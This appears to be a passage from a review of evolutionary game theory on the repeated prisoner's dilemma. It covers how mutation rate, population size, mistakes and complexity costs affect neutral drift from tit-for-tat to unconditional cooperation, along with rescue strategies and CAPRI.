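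This process differs from the failed invasions in Sigmund's analysis because the defectors never have to multiply. Their constant presence counteracts each small increase in ALLC before the population reaches a mixture in which defectors could spread.

### Why the same trickle works better in a large population

A small payoff difference has more influence on drift in a large population, because a mutant must overcome it over more steps to take over. Suppose that defectors always make up exactly 1% of the population, and that TFT and ALLC compete for the rest. With the standard payoffs, TFT earns 0.009 more than ALLC. With β = 1 and N = 100, this difference lowers the chance that an ALLC mutant takes over from 1% to about 0.6%. With N = 1,000, it lowers the chance from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

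Mutation also produces ALLC players, which works in the opposite direction. In a rough calculation for the three-strategy example above, with equal mutation into each strategy, doubling a low mutation rate doubles the inflow of ALLC players, but it also doubles the number of defectors and therefore the selection against ALLC. In a very large population, inflow and selection balance when ALLC makes up about 11% of the population, whatever the mutation rate. Defectors cannot start to spread until ALLC reaches 22%.

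The mutation rate affects how closely selection keeps the population to that balance. With one mutant per generation in the whole population, chance typically moves ALLC's share about ten percentage points away from 11%, which is enough to reach the danger zone often. With ten mutants per generation, the typical deviation is about three points. In this calculation, the deviation depends on Nμ, the number of mutants per generation, so a population of 100 would need a mutation rate of 0.1 to match a population of 1,000 with a rate of 0.01. At a rate as high as 0.1, however, random choices would overwhelm selection and the balance would no longer hold.

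Average cooperation alone cannot show whether this happens in a full simulation, because it rises both when cooperative periods last longer and when defective ones end sooner. One has to measure how long each kind of period lasts.

### Nowak's larger populations

Nowak made these measurements in August 2026, using a process simple enough to simulate with up to 100,000 players. Each generation, every player chooses one partner at random and may be chosen by others, so the average player takes part in two repeated games. Each player then either mutates or compares their total payoff from those games with a role model's. Increasing the number of chosen partners from 1 to 100 barely changed the results.

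The players used strategies that remember one or two rounds. Nowak gave each probability in a mutant strategy a one-in-three chance of being the lowest permitted value, 0.0001, a one-in-three chance of being the highest, 0.9999, and otherwise a random value between them. Strategies close to TFT, GTFT and ALLC therefore appeared much more often than they would in uniform draws.

For the donation game, Nowak divided the average payoff by b − c, which gives exactly the share of cooperative moves. A population entered the cooperative state when this share rose above 90% and left it when the share fell below 70%. It entered the defective state below 10% and left it above 30%. At other times, it counted as intermediate. The gaps between the entry and exit levels kept small fluctuations from being counted as repeated collapses and recoveries.

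The detailed measurements are for memory-one strategies in a very demanding game, where the cost is 95% of the benefit. Each combination of settings had ten runs of 100 million generations. The average lengths of cooperative periods at β = 10 depended strongly on population size:

| N | How cooperative periods change as mutation increases | Longest periods at intermediate rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | They become steadily shorter | None |
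| 500 | They shorten, then recover, but not quite to their original length | About 15,000 generations, near μ = 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | They shorten, then grow to about 2.5 times their original length | About 50,000 generations, near μ = 0.0003 |

*Cooperative periods in Nowak's simulations at c/b = 0.95. At all three sizes, very high mutation rates end cooperation quickly.*

Mutation rate affected the length of defective periods similarly at all three population sizes. At low mutation rates, these periods lasted between 80,000 generations in the largest population and 270,000 in the smallest. Near μ = 0.005, they lasted only a few hundred. Nowak attributes this to the supply of strategies resembling TFT, which must form small clusters before they can invade ALLD. At still higher rates, defective periods lengthened again.

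Under the logic of rare mutation, each new mutant would have the same chance of ending a period whatever the mutation rate. Ten times as many mutants would then make both cooperative and defective periods ten times shorter, leaving the share of time spent cooperating unchanged. Defective periods in the population of 1,000 roughly followed this pattern, becoming a few hundred times shorter as the mutation rate rose five-hundredfold, from 0.00001, the lowest value simulated, to 0.005.

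Cooperative periods became longer between μ = 0.00001 and μ = 0.0003, even though the supply of mutants rose thirtyfold. This is much better evidence for slower drift than a rise in average cooperation, because a faster escape from defection could raise the average but could not make cooperative periods last longer. Nowak attributes the longer periods to the diverse communities that mutation maintains in large populations, which slow the drift of reciprocators towards ALLC.

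In the population of 100, mutation shortened cooperative periods at every rate. Average cooperation was still highest at an intermediate rate, so periods of defection must have shortened even more. This complicates Tkadlec and colleagues' account of populations of this size. Occasional defectors may still have reduced the harm done by each ALLC mutant, but in Nowak's game they did not make cooperation last longer. Nowak's game was harsher, with a cost of 95% of the benefit, and its mutations were different, so the two sets of simulations do not directly conflict.

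At β = 10, a mutation rate of 0.0003 produces a new strategy about every three generations in a population of 1,000 and about every thirty-three in a population of 100. The smaller population therefore goes much longer without defectors, and ALLC can drift freely during those gaps. Raising its mutation rate enough to fill the gaps also makes each generation more erratic, because with so few players, a few mutants and some chance imitation can start a collapse.

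### How far cooperation extends

With stronger selection (β = 100), the population of 1,000 spent more than 90% of its time in the cooperative state at all mutation rates between 0.0003 and 0.04. At rates below 0.0001, it spent more time in the defective state than the cooperative one. At rates above roughly 0.05, it was nearly always in the intermediate state, because random changes outpaced selection.

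Larger populations could sustain cooperation even when it was barely worthwhile. In simulations with populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation remained high at cost-to-benefit ratios up to 0.997, then collapsed between 0.997 and 0.998. At a ratio of 0.997, a player gives up 99.7 units to provide 100, so mutual cooperation leaves each player only 0.3 units better off than mutual defection. As the ratio rose, populations of 10,000 cooperated more than populations of 1,000. Results varied most between runs just before the collapse.

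Population size had an equally clear effect at a ratio of 0.99. With β = 10 and ten mutants per generation, cooperation failed completely in populations below about 2,500. Above that, it rose with population size, reaching about 91% at N = 100,000. Nowak used lower mutation rates for larger populations, so they did not receive more mutants per generation.

This is the opposite of the rare-mutation theorem, in which a larger population is more certain to defect. The theorem takes the limit of zero mutation before the limit of large population size, so there is no steady supply of defectors. Nowak assumes that mutants arrive in every generation, however large the population is. Whether a larger population helps cooperation therefore depends on how the mutation rate changes with population size.

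Selection can also be too strong for cooperation. In a population of 100 at β = 10,000, the cooperative share of time never exceeded about 15%. Populations of 1,000 could still cooperate almost completely at that strength, but only within a narrow range of high mutation rates. Nowak argues that strong selection makes both cooperation and defection harder to leave, and that a defecting population then needs many more mutants to escape.

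Cooperation also depends on the kind of mutation. With mutants drawn uniformly, many of the games that Nowak studied remained far from their highest payoff. Nowak also cites earlier work by García and Traulsen and by Stewart and Plotkin, in which there was less cooperation when mutants resembled their parents more closely. Frequent mutation therefore protects cooperation only if it produces defectors often enough to oppose ALLC and reciprocators often enough to end defection.

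### Neutrality and its interruption

In these models, selection between reciprocators and ALLC is the main protection for cooperation, and it operates only when the two differ in fitness. The control with a second copy of ALLD supports this, because removing the neutral alternative was enough to keep cooperation high even when mutation was rare.

Neutrality still helps by slowing the replacement of TFT by ALLC. If ALLC had an advantage over TFT, as it does in the 2007 model with mistakes, it could take over quickly in a population of any size. A neutral ALLC mutant takes over only once in N attempts, which leaves time for defectors to appear and give TFT an advantage. Without defectors, slow drift protects TFT only temporarily.

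Neutrality is also only approximate in Nowak's simulations, even without new mutants. Every probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.9999, so even the most reliable cooperators occasionally defect and their partners occasionally retaliate. The simulations therefore show that diversity can prolong cooperation when lenient and strict strategies do almost equally well, but they do not test a population whose members are exactly neutral until a defector arrives.

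The strongest evidence that drift can undermine cooperation comes from populations with far fewer mutants than Nowak's standard simulations. In García and van Veelen's examples, a new mutant appeared only once every ten to twenty generations. Nowak's simulations of 1,000 players had ten in every generation, at least a hundred times as many. When mutants were as rare as in García and van Veelen's examples, Nowak's population of 1,000 also spent more time defecting than cooperating.

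How often mutants appear could therefore explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because García and van Veelen's players can also use strategies such as suspicious TFT, whose failed invasions make a population more lenient. No simulation described here combines their unlimited set of strategies with ten or more mutants per generation. Such a simulation would show whether a diverse community still resists drift when mutants can exploit forgiveness in so many ways.

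## Conditional cooperators that appear only when defectors do

In the models so far, cooperation survives an invasion only if enough conditional cooperators are present when defectors arrive, or if frequent random mutation keeps supplying them. Pal and colleagues study a third possibility, a population of unconditional cooperators that produces conditional ones only while defectors are present. Drift towards ALLC would then do no harm, because the population starts as ALLC and is meant to return to it. Their motive is partly ethical, since they regard retaliation as a problem in itself and want to confine it to emergencies.

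### The rescue process

The game is so long that the first round has no effect on average payoffs, and players occasionally make mistakes. Everyone plays ALLC until one player switches to ALLD. The population then evolves by a Moran process with β = 1.

ALLD players always have ALLD offspring, and players of the rescue strategy X always have X offspring. The offspring of an ALLC player is normally ALLC too, but if the population contains at least k defectors, the offspring adopts X with probability μ. At k = 1, a single defector triggers this response, which stops when the last defector dies.

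The process can end with everyone playing ALLC again, everyone playing ALLD, or everyone playing X. Without a rescue strategy, only the first two outcomes are possible, and a defector earns c + b/(N − 1) more than a cooperator whatever the mix of the two. With N = 100, b = 5 and c = 1, this advantage is 1.05, and a single defector has about a 65% chance of taking over.

With three strategies, a population of 100 has 5,151 possible compositions, all but three of them mixed. The recursion behind the fixation probability for two strategies therefore becomes thousands of linked equations, which Pal and colleagues solve together as

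B = (I − Q)⁻¹R,

where Q contains the probabilities of moving between mixed compositions, R contains those of moving from a mixed composition to a final one, and I is the identity matrix. The row of B for 99 ALLC players and one defector gives the chances of the three outcomes.

### Why tit-for-tat is the best rescuer

Pal and colleagues tried all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies as X, with N = 100, b = 5, c = 1 and k = 1. TFT restored ALLC most reliably. The only other strategy with a comparable effect was firm-but-fair, which plays like TFT except that it cooperates after both players defect.

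Four of the strategies show what a rescuer needs. The last column gives the chance that ALLC takes over again from a single ALLC player among 99 players of X, with no defectors left.

| X | X against itself | X against ALLC | ALLC against X | ALLD against X | ALLC returns from one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 86% |
| Firm-but-fair | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 63% |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 | 1% |
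| Win-stay, lose-shift | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | practically 0 |

*Payoffs per round with rare mistakes, for b = 5 and c = 1. The last column assumes N = 100 and β = 1.*

TFT gives defectors nothing, but it loses to ALLC once the defectors are gone. Two TFT players earn only 2 against each other because of mistakes, while ALLC earns 4 against every remaining player, so even a single surviving ALLC player will probably take over.

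ALLC starts to regain ground well before the defectors disappear. If x, y and z are the shares of ALLC, TFT and ALLD, the payoffs in a large population give

TFT − ALLC = cz − (b − c)y/2,

which is z − 2y in the example. TFT therefore does better than ALLC only while defectors outnumber TFT players by more than two to one. ALLC in turn earns more than ALLD as soon as TFT exceeds c/b, or 20% of the population.

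Win-stay, lose-shift also removes defectors, but then it replaces ALLC. When a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by mistake against an ALLC player, it earns the highest payoff, so it keeps defecting until another mistake makes it stop. It therefore defects against ALLC in about half of the rounds, earning an average of 4.5 per round while ALLC earns 1.5. If ten win-stay, lose-shift players remain among 90 ALLC players when the last defector dies, they take over more than 99% of the time.

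With four of the 16 strategies as X, defectors took over more often than if ALLC had never mutated. One of these is ALLD, and another is the reverse of TFT, which defects after the partner cooperates and cooperates after the partner defects.

Pal and colleagues also searched among strategies that choose their moves probabilistically, using populations of 50. The best reactive strategies were close to TFT, and at some mutation rates TFT itself was the best. When all memory-one strategies were allowed, the best rescuer always cooperated fully with ALLC and defected fully against ALLD.

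### A late response

With the threshold raised to k = 25, conditional cooperators don't appear until a quarter of the population defects. Every conditional strategy then does worse, and Pal and colleagues find that most have almost no chance of restoring ALLC. Only TFT still brings that chance close to one.

The payoffs against ALLD suggest why. A conditional cooperator that appears late may have to spread when most ALLC players are gone and nearly everyone it meets defects. In a game this long, two TFT players in 100 are enough for TFT to earn more than the defectors. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates with a defector every other round. Without ALLC players, it would need more than 27 players in 100 to earn more than the defectors, and firm-but-fair would need more than 53.

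The exact form of the trigger matters less for TFT. When the probability of switching rose in proportion to the number of defectors, TFT did about as well as when the probability was fixed at one half from the first defector onwards. Most other rescuers did better with the gradual response, but firm-but-fair did considerably worse.

### The rescuer's payoff against itself

Five payoffs determine how well X performs: what it earns against ALLC, ALLD and itself, and what ALLC and ALLD earn against it. If X cooperates fully with ALLC and defects fully against ALLD, only its payoff against itself, r, can vary, between 0 and b − c.

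A high r helps X displace ALLD, because X players earn more when they meet one another, but it also makes it harder for ALLC to displace X once the defectors are gone. In a mixture of only ALLC and X, ALLC's payoff exceeds X's by (b − c − r)y, where y is the share of X. With b − c = 4, this difference is 2y for TFT and only y for a rescuer with r = 3.

The best r depends on the mutation rate, μ. When μ is low, few rescuers appear, so each must be effective against defectors, and a high r is best. As μ rises, more rescuers appear, so a lower r is enough and makes the return to ALLC easier. At still higher rates, the best r rises again, probably because ALLC keeps losing offspring to X until the last defector dies, so removing defectors quickly matters more. The best r is higher when the response begins at ten defectors than when it begins at one.

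### When the rescuer and ALLC are neutral

At r = b − c, X earns the same as ALLC when defectors are absent and cz more when they are present, so selection never favours ALLC over X. TFT reaches the limit r = b − c if the only mistakes are accidental acts of cooperation, which cannot start a series of retaliations.

Once the last defector dies, only drift can restore ALLC, and ALLC's chance of taking over equals its share of the population at that point. If 30 ALLC players and 70 neutral rescuers remain, ALLC takes over 30% of the time. If the rescuers instead played TFT and players made ordinary mistakes, the same mixture would almost certainly return to ALLC.

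The strategy (1, 1, 1, 0), which defects only after both players have defected, is an example of this case. Pal and colleagues group it with the rescuers that outcompete ALLC, but in their payoff table it and ALLC are neutral relative to each other once defectors are gone. Selection then neither favours nor opposes ALLC, so ALLC does not reliably return.

Failing to restore ALLC matters much less here than elsewhere, because a population of neutral rescuers cooperates as fully as a population of ALLC players and can resist defectors without a trigger. This outcome is a failure only if the aim is to eliminate retaliation itself.

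A related model suggests that a neutral rescuer would probably replace ALLC permanently if defectors kept reappearing. In Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, some players on a grid contribute to a common pool, and some contributors also pay to fine neighbours who do not. Once everyone contributes, punishers earn the same as other contributors, and drift alone takes an extremely long time to remove either type. But even arbitrarily rare defectors give punishers an advantage and speed up their takeover.

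### Why an intermediate mutation rate is best

If μ is too low, the defectors win before enough rescuers appear. A rough calculation for N = 100 gives 200 to 250 ALLC births during an ALLD takeover. At μ = 0.01, only two or three of these births would produce a rescuer, and some of those would come too late to matter.

If μ is too high, the population gets rid of the defectors but also loses ALLC. At μ = 1, every offspring of an ALLC player is an X player as long as any defector survives, so the number of ALLC players can only fall. Pal and colleagues attribute failures at high rates to populations left with far more X than ALLC. For TFT, however, ALLC usually recovers from even one player (last column of the table), so most failures must come from ALLC disappearing completely.

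A second switch solves this problem by making X players have ALLC offspring once the defectors have gone. Every population that defeats ALLD then eventually returns to ALLC, so it no longer matters whether X can give way to ALLC without the switch. At low and moderate values of μ, a strategy that cooperates only after exploiting its partner even does slightly better than TFT.

### The infinite population

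For very large populations, Pal and colleagues add mutation from ALLC to TFT to the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(π of ALLC − π̄) − μx

dy/dt = y(π of TFT − π̄) + μx

dz/dt = z(π of ALLD − π̄)

The payoffs are b(x + y) − c for ALLC, (b − c)(x + y/2) for TFT and bx for ALLD. Here μ is a rate per unit of time, so it can exceed 1.

Without defectors, ALLC gains on TFT through selection and loses to it through mutation. The two balance when TFT's share is √(2μ/(b − c)). Defectors cannot invade this mixture if TFT's share is above (c + μ)/b. The lowest mutation rate that makes it large enough is

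μ₁ = c²/(b − c) − b[√(1 + c²/(b − c)²) − 1],

which is about 0.096 for b = 5 and c = 1. This is also the rate that maximises ALLC.

| μ | ALLC | TFT | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| 0.096 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| 2 or more | 0% | 100% | 0% |

*Stable mixtures for b = 5 and c = 1.*

Below μ₁, more mutation helps ALLC by reducing the number of defectors. Above μ₁, the defectors are gone, and more mutation only turns more ALLC players into TFT players. A higher cost makes ALLC much harder to maintain. At c = 3, ALLC reaches only 30% even at the best mutation rate, which is about 0.49.

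If TFT were exactly neutral towards ALLC, selection would not offset the mutation. Without defectors, the first equation would reduce to dx/dt = −μx, and ALLC would disappear for any μ > 0.

In these equations, however, ALLC players mutate at the same rate whether or not defectors are present, as Pal and colleagues state in their supplement. The result therefore concerns a permanent supply of TFT rather than a response to defectors, and ALLC never makes up the whole population. Still, it shows that supplying TFT when there are no defectors need not lower the average payoff much. At μ₁, the average payoff is 3.90, compared with 4 in a population of ALLC players.

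The steady mixture also depends on which encounters lower TFT's payoff. Here TFT loses only when it meets another TFT player, so its disadvantage vanishes when it is rare. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* instead subtracts a fixed amount from TFT's payoff in every encounter, and the same mutation can then produce endless cycles.

### What the rescue takes for granted

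The finite model assumes that the number of defectors in a population can be detected. At k = 1, one defector among a hundred players changes how every ALLC player reproduces, including those who have never met it. The results for k = 25 make this less worrying, because TFT tolerates a long delay. But those results do not cover signals that reach only some players, or false alarms triggered by accidental defections.

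A more demanding assumption is that ALLC players switch to a useful strategy. Random mutation among the 16 strategies would produce TFT one time in sixteen and one of the four harmful strategies one time in four. Pal and colleagues choose X before the invasion and hold it fixed, so some earlier process must have produced the right response.

The right response also depends on the invader. The alternator, which defects in every other round, is a counterexample to Pal and colleagues' claim that testing only ALLD involves no loss of generality. Against ALLC, the alternator earns 4.5 and TFT earns 4, while both earn 2 against TFT and against alternators. A TFT rescuer therefore earns less than the alternator as long as any ALLC players remain, and only continued mutation can make TFT common. A trigger that counts only ALLD players would not respond to alternators.

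The ability to switch to TFT could also be lost to drift. Before an invasion, an ALLC player whose offspring would never switch earns as much as one whose offspring would, so selection does not preserve this ability. During an invasion, selection may oppose it, because players who switch to TFT help to remove the defectors and then die out, leaving a population descended from those who did not switch. Pal and colleagues rule this out by keeping μ the same for all ALLC players. Their model therefore moves the problem of drift from TFT's retaliation to the readiness to adopt TFT.

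In other models too, some strategies help cooperation and then disappear. In Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2022), *When costly migration helps to improve cooperation*, some cooperators give up part of their payoff to monitor their surroundings and move away from defectors. At intermediate population densities, they first escape exploitation and are then replaced by cooperators who stay put and keep that payoff. A strategy that later disappears can also help defectors. In one version of the punishment model, ordinary cooperators spread along the borders between punishers and defectors, which lets the defectors eliminate the punishers and then the cooperators.

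In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), once defectors are gone, conditional cooperators decline because they sometimes withhold help from one another, and unconditional cooperators return. Defectors can then invade again unless their arrival triggers the return of conditional cooperators.

A population could instead keep its protectors permanently. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) considers "protective" strategies, which treat each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator. Exploiting unconditional cooperators then benefits a strategy only if the ratio of unconditional cooperators to protectors is high enough. This removes the need for a timely switch, but protectors must know how an opponent would behave towards someone else.

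## Mistakes and small costs that end neutrality

Mistakes were useful in the rescue model of Pal and colleagues because accidental feuds between tit-for-tat (TFT) players let ALLC return once the defectors had gone. In a population where TFT cannot return when defectors arrive, the same advantage for ALLC is a danger. TFT and ALLC are exactly neutral only if nobody makes mistakes and the ability to retaliate costs nothing, and few real populations are likely to meet both conditions.

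### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Two TFT players cooperate until one of them defects by mistake. They then take turns defecting until there is another mistake. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects, both defect until one cooperates by mistake, which starts the alternation again.

Suppose two TFT players each err with a small probability ε per round. Either player's mistake can turn mutual cooperation or mutual defection into alternation, so each change has probability 2ε. Alternation turns into mutual cooperation with probability ε and into mutual defection with probability ε. These flows balance when the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. All four outcomes of a round are then equally common, so the players average only (b − c)/2. Because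 ε cancels out, the loss in an endless game is the same however rare mistakes are.

Mistakes do less damage in short games because many games end before anyone makes one. The next table gives payoffs when players make the wrong move 1% of the time. It includes contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, which both recover from mistakes.

| Common strategy | It earns against itself | ALLC earns against it | ALLD earns against it |
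|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1.831 | 1.954 | 0.340 |
| GTFT, q = 0.3 | 1.948 | 1.961 | 1.126 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 1.963 | 1.954 | 0.343 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.945 | 1.594 | 1.569 |

*Payoffs per round with 1% mistakes, for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.*

With mistakes, ALLC has an advantage of 0.123 in a population of TFT players. When N = 100 and β = 1, a single ALLC mutant has about a 10% chance of spreading far enough for defectors to invade, compared with 1.6% under pure drift. In larger populations, the chance under drift keeps falling, but the chance with mistakes stays above 10%.

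Without mistakes, TFT earns more than ALLC whenever there are any defectors, but with a 1% mistake rate, it catches up with ALLC only when defectors make up about 12% of the population. Mistakes affect generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) much less, because its forgiveness soon ends the retaliation that follows a mistake. ALLC earns only 0.014 more than GTFT, and GTFT catches up when defectors make up about 2% of the population.

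Mistakes also affect how a population escapes defection. When a defector cooperates by accident, a suspicious TFT player cooperates in the next round and gets nothing in return, so a rare suspicious TFT player earns slightly less than the defectors around it. But when two suspicious TFT players meet, a mistake can start cooperation between them. Once they make up about 7% of the population, they earn more than ALLD players. In a population of 100 with β = 1, mistakes raise a single suspicious TFT mutant's chance of taking over from 1% to a little over 2%.

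### How mistakes can make a strategy stable

Two years after his paper with Lorberbaum, Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that mistakes can restore evolutionary stability. To be stable, a strategy must be a "strong perfect equilibrium" against itself, meaning that it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

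If players make mistakes, every sequence of moves eventually occurs, and a mutant that responds to a sequence differently from the residents earns less when that sequence occurs. Mistakes therefore reveal the hidden differences that allow indirect invasions.

TFT does not meet Boyd's condition. Suppose a TFT player's partner has just defected by mistake. Retaliating starts a run of alternating defections worth 1.11 per round, while forgiving restores mutual cooperation, worth 2 per round. The best response is to forgive, but TFT retaliates.

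Boyd's examples of strategies that meet the condition are ALLD and a modified version of TFT. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) analyses one such modification, contrite tit-for-tat, and traces it to a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden. Under this strategy, each player is in good or bad standing. A player is provoked when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing. Players lose good standing only by defecting without provocation, and regain it by cooperating. Contrite tit-for-tat defects when provoked and otherwise cooperates.

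After a mistaken defection, the player who erred is in bad standing and cooperates in the next round, while the partner defects. Both are then in good standing and cooperate again. Each has a reason to follow the rule. The partner earns 3 by defecting in that round instead of 2 by forgiving, and later rounds are the same either way. The player who erred loses 1 by cooperating during the punishment, but defecting would prolong the partner's defection. Cooperating is better if δb > c, which is also the condition for TFT to resist defectors.

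In the table, ALLC earns 0.009 less than contrite tit-for-tat because ALLC never defects, even when provoked. Defectors earn almost as little against contrite tit-for-tat as they do against TFT. According to Boerlijst and colleagues, contrite tit-for-tat is also as good as TFT at invading defectors.

It can still break down if players misperceive a move. Suppose a player wrongly believes that the partner defected, and defects as punishment. The partner sees this as unprovoked and punishes it in turn. Each player now believes that the other is at fault, and they take turns defecting, as two TFT players do after a mistake. Boerlijst and colleagues propose a strategy called prudent Pavlov, which uses different rules for standing and withstands both kinds of mistake.

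Boyd's result applies to both defection and cooperation, so it does not predict which will prevail. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that mistakes can make some conditional cooperators stable, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift became prominent through *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), which found it unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations. Players using it need no record of standing. They repeat their last move if it earned b or b − c, and change it if it earned 0 or −c.

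When one of two such players defects by mistake, that player earns b and defects again. The partner loses c and switches to defection. Both then earn 0 in a round of mutual defection, so both switch back to cooperation.

Because win-stay, lose-shift exploits ALLC after such a mistake, selection opposes any drift into ALLC. With a 1% mistake rate, a rare ALLC player earns 0.351 less than the win-stay, lose-shift residents. Even when ALLC is common, win-stay, lose-shift earns 2.109 against it, compared with the 1.980 that ALLC earns against itself.

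Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to ALLD because it cooperates with ALLD every other round, which gives ALLD an average payoff of b/2 per round in a long game. It can resist defectors only if the b − c it earns against itself exceeds b/2, so b/c must exceed 2. In shorter games, b/c must exceed (1 + δ)/δ, which is 2.11 for δ = 0.9.

Imhof and colleagues prove that this threshold also determines the long-run outcome in large populations with rare mutation and rare mistakes. With ALLC, ALLD, TFT and win-stay, lose-shift available, the population settles on win-stay, lose-shift if b/c is above 2 and on ALLD if it is below 2. Without TFT, b/c must be at least 3, because win-stay, lose-shift then has to displace ALLD by itself. It can do so more easily than the reverse only if it earns more in an even mixture of the two:

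(b − c)/2 − c/4 > b/4, which gives b > 3c.

TFT lowers the threshold by invading ALLD first, although it never becomes the long-run outcome itself.

The change is sharp in their calculations for a population of 10,000 with c = 1. At b = 2, the population spends 92% of its time at ALLD and 6% at win-stay, lose-shift. At b = 2.5, it spends 97% at win-stay, lose-shift. Adding a version of GTFT that forgives one defection in ten makes cooperation common even at b = 1.5, where the population spends 63% of its time at GTFT. A version that forgives half of all defections accounts for less than 1% of the time.

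This solution also requires both players to move at the same time. Win-stay, lose-shift no longer corrects mistakes if they take turns. In the payoff table of *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, win-stay, lose-shift earns 106.5 per game against itself, while Forgiver, another name for firm-but-fair, earns 174.8 against itself. ALLC earns slightly more against Forgiver, 177.2, so selection favours the spread of ALLC in a population of Forgivers. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that no cooperative memory-one strategy is evolutionarily stable when players take turns and make mistakes.

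### Strategies that can tell ALLC apart

A longer memory makes it possible to exploit ALLC without being exploited by defectors. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched for strategies that achieve this in an endless game with rare mistakes. They set three requirements:

- **Efficiency.** Two players who use the strategy cooperate almost all the time.
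- **Defensibility.** No opponent ever earns more than the player.
- **Distinguishability.** The player earns strictly more than an ALLC partner.

A friendly rival is a strategy that meets the first two requirements. The third requirement is meant to stop neutral drift towards ALLC, which can otherwise occur because a friendly rival may cooperate with ALLC indefinitely and earn the same payoff.

No deterministic strategy that remembers only one round is a friendly rival. Of the 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds, eight are friendly rivals, and four of those can distinguish ALLC. A supercomputer search of the roughly 18 quintillion strategies that remember three rounds found 7.0 trillion friendly rivals, a tiny fraction of the total. Of these, 4.3 trillion can distinguish ALLC.

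Murase and Baek focus on one that they call CAPRI, after its five rules:

1. Cooperate if both players have been cooperating.
2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
3. Punish a partner's defection by defecting once.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

The next table shows what happens after a CAPRI player defects by mistake in round 1.

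| Round | CAPRI player | CAPRI partner | CAPRI player | ALLC partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (mistake) | C | D (mistake) | C |
| 2 | C | D | C | C |
| 3 | C | C | D | C |
| 4 | C | C | D | C |
| 5 onwards | C | C | D | C |

*Moves after one mistake, against another CAPRI player (left) and against ALLC (right). C is cooperation and D is defection.*

A CAPRI partner punishes the mistake in round 2, and both players then return to cooperation. If the partner is ALLC, it does not punish the mistake, and the resulting history fits none of CAPRI's first four rules, so the CAPRI player defects from round 3 on. Only two further mistakes close together can restore cooperation. If mistakes are rare, CAPRI therefore earns close to b per round against ALLC, and ALLC loses close to c.

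CAPRI cooperates once against ALLD and then defects. Unlike win-stay, lose-shift, it does not keep returning to cooperation, so it does not require b/c to exceed 2.

Murase and Baek prove that friendly rivals are evolutionarily robust for every population size N and strength of selection. A mutant cannot earn more against residents than residents earn against each other, and it cannot outscore a resident it plays. Every term in the resulting bound on the mutant's fixation probability therefore favours the residents, so that probability is at most 1/N.

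The simulations mostly used populations of 50 with b = 3, c = 1 and one mistake per thousand moves. One mutant in a hundred used CAPRI, and the rest came from a grid of 121 reactive strategies. CAPRI became far more common than the other strategies under almost all the conditions tested. The main exceptions were populations of two players and extremely low mistake rates.

Being able to distinguish ALLC does not prevent drift into every lenient strategy. For example, a mutant can copy CAPRI except that, when its partner has defected three times in a row, it cooperates if its own last three moves were DDD, DCC or CCC. A single mistake between cooperators never leads to these histories, so the payoffs of CAPRI and the mutant against each other approach b − c as mistakes become rarer. But against ALLD, the mutant defects for three rounds and then cooperates indefinitely, so defectors can invade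 once the mutant is common.

Unless mistakes are extremely rare, selection even favours this mutant at first. Two mistakes in quick succession can leave a pair of CAPRI players defecting until another mistake ends the defection, while the mutant restores cooperation without one. The simulations could not reveal this weakness because they used reactive strategies, which respond only to the partner's last move.

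### When retaliation has a cost

Keeping track of a partner's moves may take effort. Economists often measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states an automaton needs to play it, which is two for TFT and one for ALLC. TFT players who meet only cooperators never use their second state, so a mutant can save effort by dropping it.

The effect of such costs depends on their size relative to payoffs. Binmore and Samuelson's *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (1992) treats complexity as a tie-breaker that matters only between strategies with equal payoffs. TFT is then unstable because ALLC earns the same with fewer states. ALLD is also unstable if the game is endless. A mutant can use its opening moves to recognise copies of itself and cooperate with them, and those few moves do not affect its average payoff against ALLD.

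Binmore and Samuelson conclude that only outcomes with the highest total payoff can last. Tat-for-tit, which plays like win-stay, lose-shift but begins with a defection, achieves such an outcome. Two tat-for-tit players defect once and then cooperate. The opening defection uses the same state that punishes defectors, so a mutant cannot drop that state without changing how it plays against other tat-for-tit players.

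The result depends on using complexity only as a tie-breaker. Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, instead gave complexity a positive cost and found that many levels of cooperation could be stable. Volij's alternative definition puts complexity ahead of a strategy's performance against mutants, and only ALLD satisfies it.

van Veelen and García extended Cooper's approach to games of limited length, with a cost k for each state. ALLD is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Any other neutrally stable strategy must begin with at least one defection, because otherwise it would have an unused state. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, one opening defection reduces the payoff from cooperation from 2 to 1.8, before complexity costs.

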